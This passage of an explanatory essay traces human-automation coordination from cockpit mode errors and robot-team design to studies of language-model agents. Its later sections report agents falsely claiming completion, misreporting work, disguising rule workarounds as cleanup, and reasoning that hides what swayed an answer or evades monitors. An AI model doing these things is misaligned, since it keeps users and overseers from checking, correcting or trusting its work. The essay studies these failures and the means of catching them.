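3. The ice thickens and the autopilot applies more correction. The flight path still looks normal, while the margin for further correction shrinks.
4. The autopilot reaches the limit of its authority and can no longer hold the wings level. It may disconnect, or the crew may notice the roll and take over.
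5. The crew now have an aircraft that is hard to control, and they need to find out why while they are trying to steady it.

Every correction in this sequence is right. The trouble is that nothing shows the autopilot is correcting more than usual. A human pilot would probably mention that the aircraft kept pulling to one side, or a colleague might see the pilot's effort and ask about it.

A fixed-threshold alarm would be as badly timed here as elsewhere, and the crew would learn little from a sound at every correction, since most corrections are routine. Woods and Sarter wanted feedback that escalates gradually as the automation approaches its limits. They also warned that demands on a crew rise as its situation worsens, so the crew has to work out what the automation is doing when it is already busiest.

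A coding agent can fail in a similar way. It may work around a faulty component with one patch after another while the interface shows steady progress. When the patches stop working, the user takes over and has to deal with all of them as well as the original fault.

### Nagoya and the 737 MAX

On 26 April 1994 an Airbus A300-600 was approaching Nagoya, Japan, when the copilot accidentally engaged the go-around mode, which makes an aircraft abandon its landing and climb. The pilots kept trying to land. In Olson's account, which relies on a trade magazine's report of the investigation, the pilots and the automation then gave the aircraft opposing commands until it pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

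The crew could tell the aircraft was resisting them but could not identify the cause. The autopilot was raising the nose with the pitch trim, which tilts the whole horizontal part of the tail. The pilots were pushing the nose down with the elevator, a smaller surface hinged to the back of the horizontal tail. The aviation journalist David Learmount wrote that the flight recorders revealed the crew's confusion and eventual panic.

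The crew's way of redirecting the aircraft also failed. Pushing hard against an autopilot signals disagreement about as clearly as a pilot can, but the A300's design at the time did not let the crew override the autopilot that way. They acted as though they were flying an approach in an aircraft that was responding poorly, while the autopilot was carrying out a climb they had unintentionally ordered.

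In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from one sensor. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the first crew had no way of knowing it existed. Pulling back on the control column did not stop it. Pilots could switch off the electric trim that MCAS used, but they then had to restore the trim by turning a wheel by hand, which becomes very hard at high speed. Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the first crash, and the second crew switched off the electric trim but could not recover the aircraft. Knowing what the automation was doing helped them little because they had no workable way to correct its effects.

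Accidents are a poor guide to how often coordination fails, because investigators examine crashed flights most closely. Woods and Sarter noted that breakdowns between crews and automation happen occasionally in normal operations, but most have no significant consequences, largely because skilled crews recover. Olson put the accident rate at the time at under two per million departures and credited automation with much of the improvement in safety.

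### Poor feedback or too much automation?

In the title of a 1990 paper, Norman blamed inappropriate feedback and interaction rather than "over-automation". On this view, designers can keep powerful automation if they make it communicate better. Woods and Sarter agreed. They also rejected "human error" as an explanation, because a mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input depending on the mode.

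*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, had argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave the tasks they cannot automate to people. One of those tasks is monitoring, which people do badly when little happens. Another is taking over in abnormal conditions, when the work demands more skill than usual. But the operator's manual skills fade without practice, and the more reliable the automation is, the less practice the operator gets.

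The cockpit evidence gives some support to both Norman's diagnosis and Bainbridge's account. Pilots had a moving map that showed the aircraft's sideways position and where it would go next, but nothing comparable for the vertical path. Vertical navigation produced the largest group of surprises in Sarter and Woods's survey. This fits Norman's diagnosis, though the vertical modes also had more complicated logic. The question about aborting a takeoff fits Bainbridge's account better. The experimenters asked it before the aircraft had moved, so pilots had to rely on what they knew about a situation they rarely met. Better feedback over the years might have taught them more, but it would not have given them practice at aborting takeoffs.

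Better displays and regular practice can be combined, but neither gives a crew more ways to intervene. Woods and Sarter criticised designs in which people can only let the machine do the whole job or take it over completely. Taking over completely leaves the person to handle a worsening problem without support. Flight management systems offered intermediate options, and experienced pilots chose among them according to how much time they had. When they had to join a new course at low altitude, 13 of the 14 pilots used the simple control panel. For an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, 11 of them reprogrammed the computer instead.

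*Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) calls automation surprises a continuing safety concern and describes two opposed approaches to them. One measures an individual pilot's thinking against a norm, and the other looks at how people and machines make sense of a situation together. The first naturally leads to telling pilots to monitor more carefully, which Woods and Sarter had already found generally doesn't work.

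### From pilots to users of agents

Users of language-model agents make almost the same mode errors as pilots. Many coding agents have one mode in which they ask before editing files and another in which they don't, and a user who forgets which is active can approve far more than intended. Differences between software versions also cause trouble with both agents and cockpit computers. When Sarter and Woods ran their survey, the airline was using three slightly different versions of the flight management software, and the format for entering the same altitude restriction depended on the version. Pilots submitted 54 reports of entries the computer had rejected.

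Other findings should be applied to agents with more caution. Flight automation is deterministic, so the same inputs in the same conditions produce the same change of mode, and a pilot who misunderstands the system can in principle learn the correct rule. A language-model agent may respond differently to the same request, and no manual lists everything it might do. Pilots also train for months and take regular tests, while most people who use agents have never been trained to supervise them. Woods and Sarter's three conditions for surprise are therefore at least as likely to occur with agents, but the simulator percentages can't be used to estimate how often an agent's user will miss an error.

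When the displays failed to show what the automation was doing, pilots also had independent evidence from the altimeter and the movement of the aircraft. Most crews discovered a misunderstanding this way. When someone asks an agent to change two hundred files, their main evidence of what it did is the agent's own report, unless they open the files or run separate tests.

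## Robot trials and a method for designing joint work

The cockpit studies found coordination failures in automation that airlines were already using. To prevent such failures during design, engineers need more specific guidance than advice to make a machine observable and directable. Matthew Johnson and colleagues at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) developed a procedure that turns these requirements into a list of things to build. It grew out of their objections to the usual way of describing automation.

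### What levels of autonomy leave out

Designers often rank automation on a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978, after studying remotely operated underwater robots. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action, and at level 10 the computer ignores the person. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) objected that such levels describe who does what, but not how the parties depend on each other as they work.

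Part of the trouble is that "autonomy" can mean either working without help or being free from outside control. One example is a computer at about level 6 that finds the options, selects one and carries it out, but starts each step only when the person requests or approves it. The scale puts this computer in the middle, but it is fully autonomous in the first sense, because it can do the whole task, and not autonomous at all in the second, because the person controls when each step starts.

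The order of the levels is doubtful too. A computer that filters options may have made the real decision if the person can't find out what it left out, even though gathering options seems less autonomous than choosing between them. The ranking also depends on how broadly someone defines the task. The driverless cars in the Urban Challenge contest were fully autonomous on the course, but none of them could have fetched groceries from a shop.

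Some of this criticism applies to the condensed table that later writers copied rather than to the original, which ran to three pages and showed what the person and the computer each did. Sheridan and Verplank expected better computers to increase the need for interaction. Their scale is still a quick way to say whether a machine needs permission. A coding agent that waits for approval before every command is close to level 5 whether or not its user can understand the command, but that understanding greatly affects how well the two work together.

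### Interdependence analysis

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts from the ways the parties rely on each other. Some of this interdependence is "hard", meaning the work can't go ahead without it. The rest is "soft", meaning it helps but isn't essential, such as a warning or a message that someone is running late. A remedy for one dependency can create another. A blind person who gets a guide dog to find the way then needs a means of telling the dog where to go.

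Their method, interdependence analysis, goes as follows:

1. Break the work into subtasks and list the capacities that each one requires, including knowledge, skills and resources such as time.
2. List the possible arrangements of roles. With one person and one robot, either the robot does the subtask and the person helps, or the other way round.
3. Rate each party in each role, using four colours.
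4. Look for places where one party can supply what the other lacks, make the other more reliable or save the other effort.
5. Choose which of these relationships to support, then work out who must be able to see, predict and direct what.
6. Build a mechanism for each requirement, and check whether it has disturbed any of the other relationships.

The colours have different meanings in the two roles:

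| Colour | Party doing the subtask | Party helping |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must help, or the work can't be done |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

Johnson and colleagues illustrate step 5 with a robot that Terrence Fong built for his 2001 thesis. It could steer around obstacles but sometimes needed a person to judge whether one was safe to drive through. For the person to help, the robot had to show the obstacle (observability), ask before going on (predictability) and act on the answer (directability). Fong met all three requirements with a handheld computer that displayed a picture and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

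The aim is to provide enough of each property to support the chosen relationships, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

### An invented example: moving a customer database

Suppose an online shop is moving 200,000 customer records to a new database with a different structure. A language-model agent works with the manager of customer accounts, who knows a little programming. The ratings below are illustrative guesses.

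| Subtask | Capacities needed | Agent does it | Person helps | Person does it | Agent helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match old fields to new ones | Knowing what each field means in practice | Yellow | Yellow | Green | Green |
| Convert a copy of the records | Writing code and running it on every record | Green | Red | Orange | Orange |
| Merge duplicate customers | Finding duplicates; knowing which details are current | Orange | Orange | Yellow | Yellow |
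| Check the result | Comparing records; recognising errors | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Switch the live shop over | Running the command; knowing when the shop can close | Orange | Orange | Green | Green |

In the first row, the old database might have a "status" field in which the value 3 once meant "account closed" and now means "do not contact". The agent could easily guess wrong, but the manager knows the answer. She needs to see each proposed match alongside some real values from the field, and the agent has to flag its guesses before the conversion starts. To meet the requirement for directability, her corrections have to change the conversion code, not just appear in the chat.

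Merging duplicates involves hard interdependence, because the agent can find two records for one customer but can't tell which address is current. Asking the manager about each of several thousand pairs would take too much of her time. A better design lets her set a rule, such as keeping the address from the latest order, shows her which records the rule would change, and lets her pick out exceptions.

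The agent and the manager are both rated yellow on checking. The agent's tests may repeat the misunderstanding that caused an error, and the manager has time to check only a sample. She therefore needs to see old and new records side by side, taken directly from the two databases rather than from the agent's summary. The agent can help by picking out unusual records for her to check.

Once the matches are settled, the conversion doesn't need the manager's help, though she should be able to stop it. For the final switch, it makes sense for the agent to prepare the command and a way to undo it, and for the manager to decide when to run it.

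The table is also useful when the design changes. To save time, a designer might have the agent convert, merge and check the records in a single run. The manager would then lose her chance to set the rule for duplicates, and only the agent would check its work.

Johnson and colleagues expected a table to change as a robot developed. A language-model agent's ratings may shift with every new version of the model, so someone would have to retest the agent each time. The method also assumes that the designer can list the subtasks in advance, which is reasonable for a database migration but less so for an open-ended request where the agent decides on the steps as it goes.

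### The hose and the script

IHMC used Coactive Design to prepare for a disaster-response robot development contest run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. The first phase, in 2013, took place in simulation, and each team remotely operated a virtual version of the humanoid robot Atlas. The robot had to walk across mud, hills and debris, connect a hose to a spigot and open the valve, and drive a car. Teams attempted five versions of each task and had 30 minutes for each attempt. Their connection to the robot had a delay of at least half a second.

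IHMC used the analysis to decide which abilities to build into the robot. Nobody can balance a robot remotely with a half-second delay, so the team worked hard to make the walking software reliable. The operator could easily recognise the hose, so the team didn't write software to do it. The operator showed the robot where the hose was by placing a virtual one in a three-dimensional model of the scene. If the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose moved out of line with the camera image, and the operator could drag it back.

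The team also tried to automate picking up the hose by recording a successful attempt as a script and playing it back. This often failed because the robot couldn't verify its own grasp, and the operator no longer had a chance to check it. The team then made the script run one step at a time, with a preview of each movement. The operator could now spot a mistake before it happened, but still had to abandon the script and record a new one. The version that worked let the operator change, repeat or skip any step.

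Johnson and colleagues report that the team ran about ten scripts in each of the five hose attempts, and only half of the scripts finished without operator intervention. On average, the operator paused nine times per attempt to check the robot's work and made seven corrections. Eight of the 50 scripts failed, and the team recovered each time.

Rarely used controls also mattered. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by moving a virtual arm, which turned red if the real arm couldn't reach the chosen position. The other 1% set individual joints directly. According to the team, three of the five attempts would have failed without this joint control, which a designer looking only at frequency of use might well have removed.

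### What the contest results can establish

IHMC won the virtual contest among 26 qualifying teams with 52 of a possible 60 points, followed by Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 34. IHMC led because it finished more of the work. Its robot fell 12 times, as often as Worcester's, and of the nine teams in the published results, two scored higher than IHMC for speed and three scored higher for saving bandwidth.

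The next phase, in December 2013, used real robots. Sixteen teams attempted eight tasks, including climbing a ladder and closing valves, for a maximum of 32 points. According to DARPA (2013), the Japanese company SCHAFT won with 27 points and IHMC came second with 20, ahead of Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue with 18. IHMC did best of all the teams at opening doors and cutting through a wall. It finished second again in the 2015 finals, so it took first or second place in every phase (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017, *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*).

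A run of high placings suggests that the method is at least compatible with building a very good system, but it doesn't show how much the method contributed, because the teams differed in many other ways. Boston Engineering (2022) noted that some teams brought their own robots and that every team had to devise its own controls, interfaces and autonomy. Its observers linked success in the contest partly to operators' technique and training. IHMC's own account of the 2013 trials, Johnson (2015), also lists reliable hardware, sound software practice and good walking among its lessons.

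The virtual round is a better comparison because every team had the same robot, but the walking software and the operators still differed. At least one rival also built its system around an operator guiding a motion planner, so IHMC was not the only team to keep a person closely involved. IHMC also did not enter a second team that worked without the method. To measure the method's effect, an experimenter would need several design teams of similar skill, some using interdependence analysis and some not, all with the same robot and newly trained operators.

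The account of the script is more informative than the placings because it connects a particular design change to failures that the team could then recover from. It comes from the method's inventors and describes development work rather than a controlled test. But it suggests that letting operators see a mistake coming is of limited use if they can't correct it.

### Joint activity testing

A research group at Ohio State University has concentrated on measuring how well people and machines perform together. In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo describe a way of testing people and machines together on increasingly difficult cases. They want the results to help predict what will happen in untested situations. The group introduced the approach in 2020, and most of its studies since then have had 20 to 30 participants.

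*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports a much larger experiment. Its third author is the David Woods of the cockpit studies. In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about the patient. They always saw a display of vital signs and laboratory results. In some cases they also saw an algorithm's estimate of the chance of an emergency, notes highlighting relevant data, or both.

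*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without help when the algorithm's predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The percentages compare the change in participants' concern with the gap in their concern between emergency and non-emergency patients when they had no help. If that gap was three points, "100% worse" would mean that their concern moved three points in the wrong direction, enough to make a typical emergency look like a routine case.

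Some of the cases that misled participants had been easy for people without the algorithm. When the prediction was also on screen, the notes made little difference, even if the highlighted data didn't support the prediction. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said its effect "swept everything else away".

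Showing the evidence is therefore not enough if something more prominent on the same screen contradicts it. A green "all tests passed" beside a long list of an agent's changes could have the same effect on its user, though this experiment didn't test that. The study also didn't test directability, because the algorithm made a single prediction that participants couldn't question or redirect. Most participants were undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to establish how experienced staff would respond.

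The authors recommend testing people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately well or badly, and reporting the results for each kind of case separately. An average over all cases could have hidden the harm from the worst predictions. They acknowledge that these tests are slow and expensive and need considerable expertise, and they are working on software and a simplified guide.

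### The ten machine requirements

The ten machine requirements on the Human-Machine Teams website most likely come from the same laboratory. They match the "preliminary list of ten machine requirements" in *Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics* (Morey, Walli and colleagues, 2023), written by eight researchers at Ohio State and one at the company Charles River Analytics. The researchers drew up the list because they thought forty years of research on cognitive systems had produced plenty of guidance but little in a form that designers could use.

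The list came from a review of 120 articles rather than an experiment. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) reports that eight practitioners used the requirements to assess five designs, and the researchers revised the list in response to their comments. Another 13 practitioners then used the new version to rate two technologies each, and the researchers revised it again to produce the current 14 heuristics, or rules of thumb. This process can show whether practitioners understand the rules and can apply them, but not whether machines that follow the rules work better with people. Jalaeian and colleagues say this still needs to be tested.

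The most important of the ten requirements, according to Ohio State, is that a machine should show people how it is misaligned with the world, even when it has no indication of this itself. The 2025 version explains how a display could do this by showing what data the machine is using, how it interprets them and what it is trying to achieve, next to other information about the actual situation. For example, if mud covers a driverless car's camera, the software may report an obstacle on a clear road. A person who can see both the road and the software's picture of it will notice that they don't match.

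Other heuristics address problems familiar from cockpits. A display should show the current mode and what would change it, and help people predict what the machine will do next. Another heuristic is that the machine's interventions should be no more forceful than necessary. The least forceful is displaying information neutrally, followed by recommending something and then taking control. This heuristic comes with a warning, which the nurse experiment supports, that forceful but misleading interventions can badly harm people's performance.

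The heuristics were written for displays and automated aids, and some are hard to apply to agents. One is that people should have enough time to do the task without relying fully on the automation. Many people use an agent because they don't have that time, and Anthropic's heavy use of agents already breaks the rule.

The laboratory could test the heuristics with its own method, by building two versions of one tool, one that follows the heuristics and one that doesn't, and comparing how well people cope with each when the algorithm is wrong. The nurse experiment came close to this, since the notes were a kind of explanation and the heuristics recommend explanations. The notes barely helped, so a tool might technically follow one of the heuristics and still leave its users unable to catch a mistake.

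## Tests of whether agents describe their own work accurately

Checking an agent's work independently takes time, so many users rely on the agent's own account of it. These users can observe the work only to the extent that the account is accurate.

### Four kinds of text

Users may see a plan before the work starts, the model's reasoning and progress messages during it, and a report at the end. The model generates all of these from the contents of its context window, and the basic loop doesn't check them against what happened. They can diverge from the agent's actions for different reasons.

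A stated plan is a forecast that the model writes before opening most of the files. The model may be right to abandon it later, for instance if the fault turns out to be somewhere else. But the old plan stays on the user's screen unless the model or the harness updates it.

Visible reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text in which many models work through a problem before giving an answer or calling a tool. The model uses this text as input for what it generates next, so the text usually affects the result. But much of the computation happens inside the network, and something can influence an answer without appearing in the text. Some interfaces also show only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out more of what influenced the answer.

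A progress message is a short note between tool calls, such as "Running the tests now". The model often writes it before the harness has returned any result, so the message describes what the model intends to do. A status line that the harness builds from the tool call is more reliable, but it shows only which command is running, not why.

An agent's final report may compress hundreds of steps into a few paragraphs. Some of those steps may have dropped out of the context window, and the agent can easily report that the feature works when it has only shown that the tests pass. Training may make this worse. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that current training may reward correct code and completion-oriented responses because honest reporting is harder to measure.

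The studies below mostly test whether agents' stated reasoning and reports are accurate. None compares an agent's stated plan with the actions that followed, although a session log contains both.

### Does the reasoning mention what influenced the answer?

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it accurately describes what led to the answer. They can't observe this directly, so they add something that could sway the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not a reliable sign of openness.

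Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions:

1. The model answers a question with no hint.
2. It answers the same question again, now with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. If its answer changes to the hinted one, the case counts as influenced.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the reasoning and judges whether it relies openly on the hint.

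Hints written as text produced 10,276 influenced answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the hint:

| Content of the hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
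| Data attached to the question give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

In ordinary work, users often offer opinions like the professor's. A user writes "I think the bug is in the tax calculation", and the agent agrees and gives reasons. If the reasons don't mention the user's suggestion, the user may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

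These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young also scored the same answers by searching for telltale words and passing the unclear cases to a panel of three models. That method gave 82.6% overall and moved the professor hint from near the bottom to the top, at 97.3%, probably because a word search counts any mention of the professor, even if the model then reasons as though the opinion had made no difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with the Claude judge, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgement and possible changes to the model.

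The written steps can also be true when they leave out a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which tested small models, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that word searches can mislead because a model may mention a hint that had no effect. If an agent gives a sound argument for changing the tax calculation, the user can check each step but can't tell whether the agent would have reached the same conclusion without the suggestion.

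Young found a much larger gap between the reasoning and the answer shown to the user. By a rough word count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as the models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for exactly one answer, so there was little reason to discuss hints. Either way, users whose interface hides the reasoning would rarely learn about the hint's influence.

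### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

Young's models date from early 2026 or before. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that the model's monitorability was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone reading the record can work out what the model did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the findings largely to adversarial tests, in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. Few users would give that instruction, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a drop in tests without it. That drop matters more to someone who is trying to follow the work.

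In those tests, Astra performs a task and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a planted hint changed its answer, which steps it took to solve a problem, or whether it exploited a flaw in the scoring. The second model sees only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or everything. The second model's score depends on both how many real cases it catches and how many false ones it rules out, so flagging everything doesn't improve the score.

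When given only the reasoning, the second model did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was often shorter, sometimes empty, and left out or weakened evidence the reader needed. Most of the gap closed when Astra reasoned at length, except in two tests. In one, health questions included a patient's opinion, which shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. In the other, which used coding tasks that were impossible as specified, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol's reasoning more openly called it a way around the rule. OpenAI doesn't regard this as necessarily deliberate concealment, but it would make the workaround harder for a user skimming for trouble to spot.

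When the second model was given only actions and outputs, the part of the record that users are most likely to read, it did better on Astra than on Sol. Some of that gain came from quirks in the tests, but in the health test and one other, Astra's final answers did mention the planted influence more often. When given the whole record, the second model still generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

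In all these tests, a model read the reasoning and could work through the full text. A person who has only a few minutes, or who sees only a summary, may learn less from it.

### False claims of completion

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked agents' reports on real work against the record of what the agents had done. They took one report per session from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers had agreed to share between January and April 2026. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the record supported, and 57 contained three or more. They did not count a claim against the agent merely because nobody had tested it.

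Most individual claims were accurate, but users have difficulty telling which ones were not. The scores Yang and colleagues publish for an automatic checker imply that about a fifth of the 2,356 claims in its test were unfaithful.

In a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn or corrected, about 69% were classified as overstating what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to a different place from the one the user's request was tracking. Another agent reported that a fix was live and "healthy" when the health check had examined the previous version. A third tested a plug-in against a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it froze on the user's next attempt. The agents had done real work in all three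 cases, so a user who checked only for signs of activity could have missed the errors.

Other mistakes were smaller. One agent created four to-do files and reported that the number pending had risen from 6 to 14.

Agents can give correct results with inaccurate explanations. In an experiment reported in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), all 122 verdicts that the agents delivered were correct, but 16 of the responses misreported facts, which a test that scored only the verdicts would have missed.

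Agents' admissions of failure seem much more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or modify other agents, found nine final reports that the record contradicted, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was contradicted. One builder reported that its web-research agent was complete and that every citation worked, one round after an evaluator had told it that no citations matched. When the task was to modify an existing agent, the researchers tested the modified agent on new cases and compared what it reported with what it did. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered something, the agent's report contradicted its behavior in at least one case.

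Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 coding sessions, which give broader but less direct evidence. They found 16,118 moments when a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done, and 22.6% of these involved inaccurate self-reporting. This is a share of complaints rather than of tasks, and it leaves out every false report that a user believed. The share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while complaints overall became rarer. But the growth wasn't statistically significant within editor-based sessions alone or within command-line sessions alone. Some of it may reflect the growing number of command-line sessions, where complaints about inaccurate self-reporting are more common.

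### Are newer models more accurate?

Anthropic has tested whether its models report failures honestly by asking them to summarise a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. According to Digital Applied's (2026) account of the results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

OpenAI also reports progress. On coding tasks chosen to elicit misrepresentation, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't working, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. These rates are not estimates for ordinary use, because OpenAI picked difficult cases and left out the standing instructions that discourage such behaviour in its products.

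The company also replayed 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, generating a new final turn with each model. An automatic monitor flagged lower-severity problems, which include overstating success, in 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's. Some of the improvement may be due to the monitor's reliance on the models' reasoning, because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

The 37% in Yang and colleagues' study is probably out of date for the newest models, since nearly all the responses in SWE-chat that name a model came from Claude models of early 2026 or before. But Anthropic's test doesn't show that the rate has fallen to 4%, because the failures in that test are in the text that the model summarises. The most common errors in real reports concerned things the agent had never properly checked, such as whether every form on a page had been updated or whether a plug-in would start in the real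 program. A model can learn to disclose every failed test it sees and still conclude too much from the tests that pass.

The record often contains enough to catch such errors. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the report, the record and a guide to the usual kinds of mistake. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they only asked it to look for unfaithful claims, those figures were 60% and 79%. A separate check like this could spare users much of the work, although it would still miss about one unfaithful claim in eight. Missed claims can take time to resolve. In 286 cases where users had challenged a claim, this typically took three more user messages and between five and six minutes of agent time, not counting the time users spent reading and thinking.

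### When an accurate account doesn't help

All of these tests compare text with a record, and none measured whether people made better decisions after reading a report.

Most of these tests also check only the claims that a report contains. If an agent repairs the checkout page and deletes an old configuration file along the way, a report that never mentions the file contains no false claim about it. Including every change makes the report longer and can make urgent information hard to find. A report could list 40 accurate changes and mention in the thirty-first that payments will fail until someone renews a key. If the user has ten minutes before the noon sale, the report should start with the payment problem.

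An accurate report can also come too late. Suppose the agent in the customer-database example merges the duplicates and then reports, correctly, that it discarded 3,000 addresses under a rule it chose itself. By then the manager needs a backup to restore them, and any orders sent to the wrong address have already gone. A much rougher progress message before the merge could have been far more useful to her, provided the agent waited for her to approve or change the rule.

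## Benchmarks of redirecting an agent mid-task

A person who learns in time that an agent is going wrong still needs a way to redirect it. Researchers have begun to test how agents respond when someone changes their instructions partway through a task or tells them to stop.

### What an interruption has to achieve

Suppose the manager in the customer-database example notices that the agent is merging duplicate customers and keeping the oldest address for each. She types "use the address from the latest order". Four things then have to happen:

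1. The message has to reach the model while there is still merging to do.
2. The agent has to adopt the new rule for the remaining records.
3. It has to keep the work that the new rule doesn't affect, such as the converted phone numbers.
4. It has to go back and correct the merges it made under the old rule.

The harness controls the first of these. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a message typed while Anthropic's coding agent is working joins a queue, and the model receives it as soon as the running tool calls finish. An interruption takes effect sooner but discards the rest of the current turn. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes a coding assistant that also accepts messages while it works, lists comparable features in products from GitHub, Cursor and OpenAI. If the manager's agent is running one script that merges all the records, a queued message will arrive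 after the last merge, so she has to interrupt.

### InterruptBench

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested redirection with InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on five kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a map. They had Claude Opus 4.5 split each original request into a flawed first request and a later message that put it right. In an *addition*, the first request leaves out a detail. In a *revision*, it contains a mistake. In a *retraction*, it includes an extra condition that the user then withdraws. Each test runs as follows:

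1. The agent carries out the first request to the end, and the researchers count its actions.
2. They replay the same run up to 60% of that length.
3. They insert the user's message and let the agent continue.
4. They check the outcome against the original request and count how many actions the agent took after the message.

For comparison, they judged the runs in which the agent never received the message. For additions, Opus 4.5 solved 91 of 165 tasks (55%) when it received the message and 22 (13%) when it didn't. It solved 21 tasks either way, 70 only with the message and one only without it, and it failed 73 either way.

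The paper's counts give these success rates for all six models, with the rate for runs without the message in brackets:

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
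| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

The paper calls the Qwen model Qwen3-Coder-480B in its text but Qwen3-235B in every table, and doesn't make clear which one ran. The captions of the revision and retraction tables also reverse the main text's labels for tasks that the message rescued and tasks that it spoiled. The percentages above use the main text's labels, which fit the finding that agents almost never succeeded without a revision.

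Most of the successes came quickly. In the addition test, Opus had solved about 50% of the tasks within ten actions of the message and 55% within 30. The average number of actions changed by less than one for every model, but the amount of text generated varied more. Haiku produced about 1,700 more tokens per task than without the message, Sonnet about 670 more and Opus about 140 more. Haiku's extra text came mainly from tasks it failed either way, at about 2,600 tokens each. With retractions, Opus took eight fewer actions on average and generated about 1,060 fewer tokens. These figures don't show whether redirecting an agent takes fewer actions or tokens than restarting it, because the agents in the comparison runs were pursuing the wrong goal.

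Zou and colleagues also interrupted agents up to three times with a mixture of the three kinds of change. Success rose from 21% after one interruption to 36% after two and 42% after three for Opus, and from 12% to 13% to 14% for Mistral. DeepSeek's success rate rose from 12% to 21%, then fell to 20.6%. A rise is expected because each message supplies something the task requires. DeepSeek's result suggests that a later message can interfere with an earlier one, but the drop represents only one task.

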